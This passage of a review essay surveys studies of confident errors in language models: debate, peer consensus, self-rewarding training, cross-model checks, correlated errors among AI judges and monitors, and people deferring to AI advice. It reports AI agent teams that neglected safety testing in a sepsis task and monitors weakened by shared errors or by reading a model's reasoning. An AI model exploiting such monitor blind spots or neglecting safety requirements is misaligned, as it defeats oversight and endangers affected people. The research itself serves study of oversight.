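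The paper offers a mathematical explanation. Suppose each copy has a weight of 3 on the right answer and 7 on a wrong one, so it gives the right answer 30% of the time. It reads five answers from copies with the same weights and adds 1 to an answer's weight each time it appears. On average 1.5 of the five answers are right, so the copy's new probability of answering correctly is, on average,

(3 + 1.5) / (10 + 5) = 0.30

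A particular debate can drift towards either answer, but a copy's expected accuracy doesn't change. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale. The total weight has also grown from 10 to 15, so later answers will influence the copy less.

This model includes how many times each answer is given, but not the arguments for it. Debate could do better if sound arguments were more persuasive than unsound ones. Choi and colleagues also improved debate by changing the procedure to preserve right answers between rounds.

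Debate can also raise confidence on both sides. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) held 60 debates on policy questions among ten models that are now old, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini. Each side gave an opening speech, a rebuttal and a closing speech, and after each one it privately stated its probability of winning.

Only one side can win a debate, so calibrated debaters would average 50% confidence in winning. These models averaged 72.9% after their opening speeches and 83.3% after their closing ones. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides ended with at least 75% confidence. When models debated identical copies and knew their opponents were equally capable, their average confidence rose from 64.1% to 75.2%. Even when the researchers told them their chance of winning was exactly 50%, their average confidence rose from 50.0% to 57.1%.

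The rise fits the view that a model treats its own words as evidence, since each debater had just written a case for its side. But the experiment measured confidence in winning, not confidence that a factual answer is true, and the models had to defend an assigned side. The rise shrank to about 3 points when the researchers asked models to consider why the opponent might win. An assigned critic may therefore help keep a model less certain, though this result doesn't show that the model would find the right answer.

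### Groups that start mostly wrong

In *One Axis, No Brake*, Hu (2026) examined how copies of a model and different models influence each other's answers to multiple-choice questions. A model answered a question, saw how many peers had chosen each option but none of their arguments, and answered again. Some revisions corrected a mistake, and others replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

Blocking only the harmful revisions requires recognizing right answers, because a revision is harmful exactly when the original answer was right. The best signals Hu found, including stated confidence, output probabilities and probes, detected right answers with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.89 across six model families. One filter blocked about 95% of harmful revisions, but it also blocked most of the useful ones. Steering the models' activations changed how often they revised their answers but had little effect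 on the balance between harmful and useful revisions.

Hu then let groups of 6 to 24 agents revise their answers over three rounds. The table shows how often the final consensus was right, across several runs:

| Questions | Group starts mostly right | Group starts mostly wrong |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 71–100% | 0–32% |
| ARC (school science) | 94–100% | 0–36% |

A simple model explains where the tipping point lies. Let p be the share of agents that start with the right answer, and μ the share of the wrong agents that chose the most popular wrong answer. The right answer leads if p is greater than μ × (1 − p). Adding r, the ratio of the wrong agents' confidence to the right agents' confidence, gives a tipping point of

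p* = μr / (1 + μr)

With the measured averages, μ = 0.61 and r = 0.95, the tipping point is about 37%. It would be 50% if every wrong agent chose the same answer with equal confidence. A shared misconception is therefore harder to overcome than scattered mistakes, even when the same number of agents are wrong.

Adding agents did not help, and neither did hiding their confidence from each other. A group of three different models got 60% to 66% of the TruthfulQA questions right, compared with 71% to 77% for its best member. When a minority had the right answer, the majority usually outvoted it, although few questions were suitable for this test.

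Disagreement among peers protected some right answers. Models abandoned a right answer about 2.2 times as often when their peers unanimously favoured a wrong answer as when their peers were divided. A system that shows a model only the majority view removes this protection.

These groups were mostly small open-weight models from the same family. They exchanged votes without reasons, so the results show the effect of peer pressure and not of a full debate. An agent that worked through the problem again or consulted a source could bring in new information.

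### Using disagreement during training

The best evidence that dissent helps comes from training. Training a model on its own majority votes rewards its confident mistakes. Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) reduced this effect in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* by training copies of a model on different problems and having them help set each other's rewards.

They first defined three measures of what goes wrong when a model rewards itself. For each of G attempts at a problem, let r be the reward used in training, t the true reward (1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one), and s the reward the model would give itself:

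noise = (1/G) × Σ |r − t|

self-feedback = 1 − (1/G) × Σ |r − s|

skew = missed reward / undeserved reward − a / (1 − a)

Missed reward is the reward that right attempts should have received but didn't, undeserved reward is the reward that wrong attempts received, and *a* is the share of attempts that are right. If errors in the reward affected right and wrong attempts equally often, the skew would be zero. A negative skew means the errors favour wrong attempts.

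In the earlier example of a majority-vote reward, the five wrong attempts each earned 1 and the three right ones earned 0, so the noise is 1, its maximum. The self-feedback is also 1, because the reward comes entirely from the model's own votes. If the model also solves a second problem in all eight attempts, the two problems together have three missed rewards and five undeserved ones, with 11 right attempts and 5 wrong ones. The skew is then 3/5 − 11/5 = −1.6.

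Tan and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on synthetic arithmetic problems to separate the effects of the three measures. They corrupted the true rewards in controlled ways. More noise slowed learning and lowered the final accuracy, and enough of it made training collapse. At the same noise level, rewarding wrong answers did more harm than failing to reward right ones. Stronger self-feedback helped when the majority answer was right and did harm when it was wrong.

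In a related test, they trained the model on its own majority votes but corrected some of the rewards:

| Rewards corrected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 57.6% |
| 10% of undeserved rewards | 66.6% |
| 30% of undeserved rewards | 75.4% |
| All undeserved rewards | 96.0% |
| All missed rewards | 74.8% |

Correcting 30% of the undeserved rewards helped about as much as correcting all the missed rewards. Undeserved rewards were also more harmful in the earlier controlled experiment, where noise levels were equal, though here they may also have been more numerous.

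The proposed method, reinforcement learning with ensembled rewards (RLER), usually trains two copies of a model. Each copy learns from a different part of the problem set, which makes their answers diverge. Both copies attempt every problem, and the method pools their attempts to find the joint majority answer. An attempt then earns

reward = (1 − α) × share + α × majority

where "share" is the fraction of pooled attempts with the same answer, "majority" is 1 for the joint majority answer and 0 for any other, and α is the ensemble's confidence in the majority answer. The full method also uses token probabilities to calculate α, but the majority answer's share is a fair approximation.

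Suppose the first copy gives a wrong answer in six of eight attempts and the right answer in two. Training this copy on its own votes would give the wrong answer a reward of 1. The second copy gives the right answer in seven of its eight attempts, so the right answer leads by 9 to 7 when the votes are combined. With α = 9/16, the wrong answer gets a reward of 0.19 and the right one 0.81. Training favours attempts that get a higher reward than others at the same problem, so the first copy becomes less likely to repeat its mistake. But if both copies had given the wrong answer in seven of eight attempts, that answer would have received a reward of 0.98.

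RLER also limits how many attempts at each answer enter training, based on the ensemble's confidence. When the joint majority was wrong, this reduced reward noise from 65.5% to 50.5%, but many bad rewards remained. After training, RLER merges the copies into one model, which takes no more compute to run than the original.

The researchers tested a 7-billion-parameter model on six sets of competition mathematics problems and the smaller model on arithmetic. The columns headed "solved" show the share of problems with at least one right answer in 8 attempts at mathematics or 16 at arithmetic:

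| Training | Accuracy, mathematics | Solved, mathematics | Accuracy, arithmetic | Solved, arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.7% | 54.8% | 41.5% | 89.2% |
| Own majority votes | 33.0% | 47.1% | 57.4% | 60.2% |
| Best other self-rewarding method | 35.3% | 51.2% | 60.4% | 61.5% |
| RLER, two copies | 37.5% | 52.8% | 69.2% | 72.2% |
| True rewards | 38.9% | 55.5% | 93.2% | 95.5% |

On mathematics, RLER scored 2.2 percentage points (6.2%) higher than the best other self-rewarding method and 1.4 points (3.6%) lower than training with true rewards. On arithmetic, its lead over the other self-rewarding methods was larger, but it scored 24 points lower than training with true rewards. In both tests, when the models attempted each problem repeatedly, the trained model solved fewer problems at least once than the untrained model did. Training had therefore made some right answers rarer,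 as happens when it strengthens a model's existing preferences.

Most of the gain on arithmetic came from replacing the model's own vote with a joint vote of four copies, which raised accuracy from 57.4% to 67.6%. The rest of the method raised it to 71.5%. But the copies' disagreement became less useful later in training. On mathematics, the joint vote's advantage over the average copy grew from 0.5 points at the start to 4.9 partway through, then fell to 2.1 by the end. Tan and colleagues did not measure calibration, so it is unclear how often the finished model was certain of its remaining errors.

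### Acting on disagreement

Useful criticism has no effect if nobody acts on it. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied this in teams of Claude agents in *Aligning AI Teams*, which followed earlier work by Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*. In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents were told that the program should catch at least 95% of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, so they had to choose between safety and cost.

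Each team had one manager and eight programmers, who were each responsible for part of the program. The share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for programs written by teams of Claude Mythos Preview than for programs written by a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only 1 point for Sonnet 4.6. Separate reviewers, reviews among the programmers, and reviews by the manager all failed to reliably close the gap, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety didn't work either.

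Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program, notice that it missed cases and try to fix it. Across the five models, these three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. The most reliable remedy was to name one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, and have the manager write down the safety requirements. The same combination worked best on a second task, recommending news articles, though there the three behaviours explained much less of the gap. Both tasks tested how agents chose between conflicting goals, so they are only indirect evidence about confident errors.

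For factual questions, a system can treat disagreement as a reason to withhold an answer or seek more information. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, had a second model read the first model's answer and measured how improbable it found the words:

surprise = exp(−(1/T) × Σ ln p₂(yₜ))

T is the number of tokens in the answer, and p₂(yₜ) is the probability the second model assigns to token t given the question and the preceding tokens. In one example, a Llama model gave 1942 instead of 1941 as the year the United States entered the Second World War, and a Qwen model assigned 1942 a low probability.

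On MMLU's multiple-choice questions, the second model's surprise detected errors with an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. But when Qwen2.5-7B checked Llama-3-8B's answers to trivia questions, surprise scored 0.77, while the first model's own uncertainty scored up to 0.89. All the models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, and the scores cover errors at every level of confidence.

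How much such a rule helps depends on whether the models make different errors. Suppose two models each get 900 of 1,000 questions right, and a system releases an answer only when they agree. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on about 10 questions, and exactly one is right on about 180. The system releases at most 820 answers, no more than 10 of which are wrong, and can send the other questions to a person or look up the answers. If their errors are identical, the models never disagree and the system releases all 100 wrong answers. Letting the models confer until they agree could remove the disagreement that would have warned of an error, even when their errors are independent.

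## Whether checks from outside do better

When two models disagree, their answers need another look, but the disagreement doesn't show which model is right. A check from outside can settle that. Suppose a model writes a program and is 99% confident that it sorts lists correctly. Running the program on a list shows whether it sorted that list, however confident the model was. Proof checkers, which verify every step of a formal proof, and retrieved documents also provide information that doesn't depend on the model's confidence.

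### Letting a proof decide the reward

The same argument applies to training. When a model trains on its own majority votes, nothing in the process can contradict the majority, and accuracy can eventually collapse. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *JURY-RL*, add a proof checker that can withhold the reward. Their method works in four steps:

1. The model attempts a problem eight times, and its most common answer becomes the candidate.
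2. Software translates the problem and the candidate into Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check, and searches for a proof.
3. If Lean accepts a proof, every attempt that gave the candidate earns 1 point and the others earn 0.
4. If the search finds no proof, a fallback rule sets the rewards.

The system checks only one answer per problem, which keeps the cost down. A missing proof doesn't mean that the candidate is wrong, because the translation or the search can fail on a right answer. Giving every attempt zero in these cases would teach the model nothing, because training learns from differences between rewards. The fallback, called ResZero, instead penalizes the unproved candidate and divides reward among the other answers:

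reward for the candidate = −cα + cα²

reward for another answer = α × (z − z̄) + cα²

Here α is the candidate's share of the attempts and c is a constant set to 0.01. For each attempt outside the majority, z is the share of the other non-majority attempts that gave the same answer, and z̄ is the average of z. The eight rewards add up to zero.

In the earlier example, five of eight attempts gave 12 and three gave 15. If the search finds no proof for 12, each attempt that gave 12 gets a reward of about −0.002, and each that gave 15 gets about 0.004. Training then divides the rewards by their standard deviation, which turns them into −0.77 and 1.29. Plain majority voting would give the same two numbers with the signs reversed. The fallback therefore helps if 12 is wrong, but hurts if 12 is right and the search missed the proof.

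The rule also favours the runner-up over rarer answers. If four attempts give one answer, three give a second and one gives a third, the rewards per attempt are −0.0025, 0.086 and −0.25. The penalty for giving the third answer is about a hundred times the penalty for giving the unproved majority answer. A right answer that appears only once in eight attempts would therefore become even rarer.

Chen, Fu and colleagues trained three small open-weight models on 7,500 mathematics problems without using the answers. They tested the models on nine collections of questions, five of them in mathematics and two in programming. These are the average scores:

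| Model | Before training | Majority votes | JURY-RL | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 24.0% | 32.6% | 35.4% | 35.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28.0% | 30.9% | 31.9% | 31.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.5% | 41.4% | 43.9% | 43.9% |

JURY-RL beat majority voting on all three models, by 0.9 to 2.8 points, and roughly matched training on true answers. Its models also kept more alternatives available. With 4 to 16 attempts at each mathematics problem, the share they solved at least once was 1.6 to 4.1 points higher than for models trained on true answers.

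The size of JURY-RL's lead over majority voting is uncertain. The researchers also tested a version that rewarded the majority answer whenever the search found no proof. By the paper's formulas, this version is identical to plain majority voting, because the majority answer earns the reward with or without a proof. But it scored 4.4 and 7.3 points below plain voting on the two Qwen models. The paper attributes the drop to rewarding unproved majorities, but plain voting rewards them too, so the gaps probably come from something else, such as chance differences between training runs. Both gaps are larger than JURY-RL's lead over voting on the same models.

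The proof check also accepts some wrong answers. Of the answers that the pipeline accepted, 84.5% were right, compared with 75.9% for a language model acting as judge. The errors come mainly from translating problems into Lean, because a valid proof of the wrong statement still earns the reward. The pipeline also accepted only 88.0% of right answers, compared with the judge's 96.1%, and the fallback then penalized the right answers that the pipeline missed.

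*JURY-RL* does not report calibration, and the trained models answer without the proof checker, so they can still be confidently wrong. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly checks a model's attempts, but by running code, and gives the verified ones more weight in the vote, so a popular wrong answer is less likely to win.

### Familiar questions without a mechanical check

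Calculation can't establish who directed a film. Some familiar questions, such as what the main point of a letter is or whether a historical argument is fair, have no single right answer. Forecasts have right answers, but nobody can check them until the outcome is known.

Even in programming, a mechanical check may be incomplete, because a program can pass every test and still fail on an input that nobody tried. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) notes that trust in apparently correct code depends on the quality of the tests. It describes a piece of software whose faulty translation had passed as correct. The researchers found the error only when they tried a second model to save money and it disagreed with the first.

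The natural way to check an answer about a recorded fact is to retrieve a source. The source can supply a fact that the model never learned, or learned but fails to recall. But the check works only if the source is right, and a falsehood common enough to mislead a model in training may also turn up in a search.

A model usually has to interpret the source too. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) gave ten models the same evidence on 293 claims. Every model failed to reach a verdict on some claims that the reference answers marked as supported or refuted. This happened 476 times, and in 391 of those cases the model itself abstained. Some of the evidence may have been incomplete, so some abstentions may have been justified. Abstaining is also safer than confirming a falsehood, but it leaves the claim unresolved.

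### When the monitor is another model

A second language model can review almost any answer, and models catch other models' errors more readily than their own. The danger is false agreement, where both models accept the same false claim. Gorbett and colleagues give a formula for how often this happens:

false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose one model accepts 10% of false claims and the other accepts 5%. If their errors are independent, 0.5% of false claims get past both models. That share rises to 2.5% if the correlation is 0.3, and to 5% if the first model makes every error the second makes.

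*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* measured how often two models chose the same option when both were wrong. Across 71 models on one public leaderboard, where each question had three wrong options, pairs of models agreed in this way 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time by chance. Across 349 models on another leaderboard, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

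This overlap distorts how models judge each other. A model judging without an answer key overrated less accurate models because it marked the mistakes it shared with them as right. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their right answers as wrong on questions it got wrong itself.

Some wrong options are so tempting that models would agree on them more often than chance even if their errors were independent. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (Kuai, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) therefore used other models' answers to estimate how hard each question was and how tempting each wrong option was. It still found that 18 models from six families shared more wrong answers than these estimates predicted. Models acting as judges were also more likely to endorse wrong answers from models whose errors resembled their own (a correlation of about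 0.51). Giving such judges less weight raised accuracy by 3.5 points over a majority vote. But this method treats a mistake that nearly every model makes as a sign of a hard question, so it can't reveal a blind spot that all models share.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure that also takes account of the models' probabilities:

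similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that two models would give the same answer if each drew one from its own probabilities. Chance agreement is that probability for independent models of the same accuracy. Chance agreement for two models that are right 80% of the time on questions with four options is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 / 3, or about 0.653. If they actually agree 80% of the time, their similarity is about 0.42.

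Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explained some of this, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for it. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked more of a small Qwen model's answers as right than Llama-3.1-70B's (71% versus 67%), even though the small Qwen model scored lower on the multiple-choice versions of the questions (41% versus 51%).

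Across 130 models, mistakes became more similar as accuracy rose. If that trend continues, models will become less independent as monitors of one another while their errors become harder for people to find. However, these were open-weight models released by early 2025, so the trend may not hold for the leading systems of late 2026.

Most follow-up studies from 2026 found similar overlap. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, while the typical figure among people is 0.1 to 0.3. Part of that correlation may reflect surprising events that no forecaster could have predicted. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), judges from four model families supported their own family's answers 55% of the time and other families' answers 48% of the time.

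*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a cheaper kind of automatic grader. Even at high reasoning effort, the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. Grading conventions that the models hadn't been told about could explain some of these errors.

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), however, found little overlap between the errors of newer models. It had Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 check long research and programming tasks against lists of requirements. On average, only 16% of their errors overlapped in research and 21% in programming. Many of the programming errors came from differences in strictness. GPT-5.4 often treated optional conditions as requirements, while the other two sometimes overlooked missing steps. But models that differ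 in strictness can still share a false belief about a familiar fact.

A monitor can catch some shared errors without an answer key by looking for contradictions. Gorbett and colleagues asked pairs of models about opposite claims, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. In the worst case, 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false, and contradictions alone were enough to prove that at least 11% were. Half of the claims were false by design, so these shares are higher than in ordinary use. But the check misses errors where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because those answers are consistent. A firmly held false belief is likely to produce such errors.

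A monitor's independence also depends on what it reads. In a 2026 assessment of incidents involving its models, Anthropic found that a monitor was far less likely to flag a model's actions when it also read the model's reasoning.

### When the monitor is a person

People can draw on experience that no model has, and they can look things up. But a confident AI answer can stop them from admitting they don't know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied this in five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. Some could ask a language model for advice or were shown its answer without asking. The researchers chose questions that the model almost always got wrong, so relying on it was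 a poor strategy.

In one experiment, people declined to answer 44% of the questions without AI but only 3% when they could consult it. When the AI's advice appeared without their asking for it, the share of questions they declined fell from 35% to 1%. Across the groups with no money at stake, people got 27.5% of the questions right without AI and 9.2% with it. Those with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so the advice must have replaced some answers that would have been correct.

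One experiment also asked people how confident they were, on a scale from 0 to 100. In the paid groups, participants earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one:

| Group | Average confidence | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, unpaid | 29.6 | 28% |
| AI, unpaid | 75.9 | 10% |
| No AI, paid | 37.7 | 33% |
| AI, paid | 73.5 | 17% |

Without AI, people's average confidence was close to their accuracy. With AI, they took on the model's overconfidence along with its answers. Their accuracy fell, while their confidence nearly doubled in the paid groups and rose to about two and a half times as high in the unpaid groups.

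Paying people for accuracy partly helped in another experiment, where a reminder of the payment appeared with every question. People with access to AI asked for advice 4.5 times on average instead of 5.3, and their accuracy rose from 11% to 16%. They declined to answer 8% of the questions instead of 2%, but people without AI declined 41% under the same payment.

These experiments show how people respond to wrong advice, not how often AI gives it. Newer models, including GPT-5.5, often answered most of the questions correctly, though all three that the researchers checked got the hardest one wrong. The participants were not trained reviewers, and the researchers did not record whether they consulted other sources. It is also unknown whether people would defer as much to an AI that is usually right.

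*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that training on human feedback makes AI-generated research look correct to expert reviewers, which makes its remaining errors harder to spot. AI agents can also produce more work than people have time to read carefully. Reviewers might stay more independent if they answered the question or consulted a source before seeing the model's answer, but Marcoccia and colleagues did not test this.

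### The checks compared

| Check | What it adds | What it can cover | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program run | The actual result of running code | Programs and calculations | Weak tests let wrong code pass |
| Proof checker | Assurance that a formal statement follows from its assumptions | Mathematics and other problems that translate into formal statements | The translation changes the problem, or the search misses a proof of a right answer |
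| Retrieved source | A fact the model lacks or fails to recall | Recorded facts, including recent ones | The source is wrong or missing, or the model misreads it |
| Another model | Partly different knowledge and errors | Almost any question | It shares the error, or the first model's reasoning misleads it |
| Person | Separate knowledge, experience and access to sources | Almost any question, but only a small share of all answers | The person adopts the model's answer, or has too little time or knowledge to check it |
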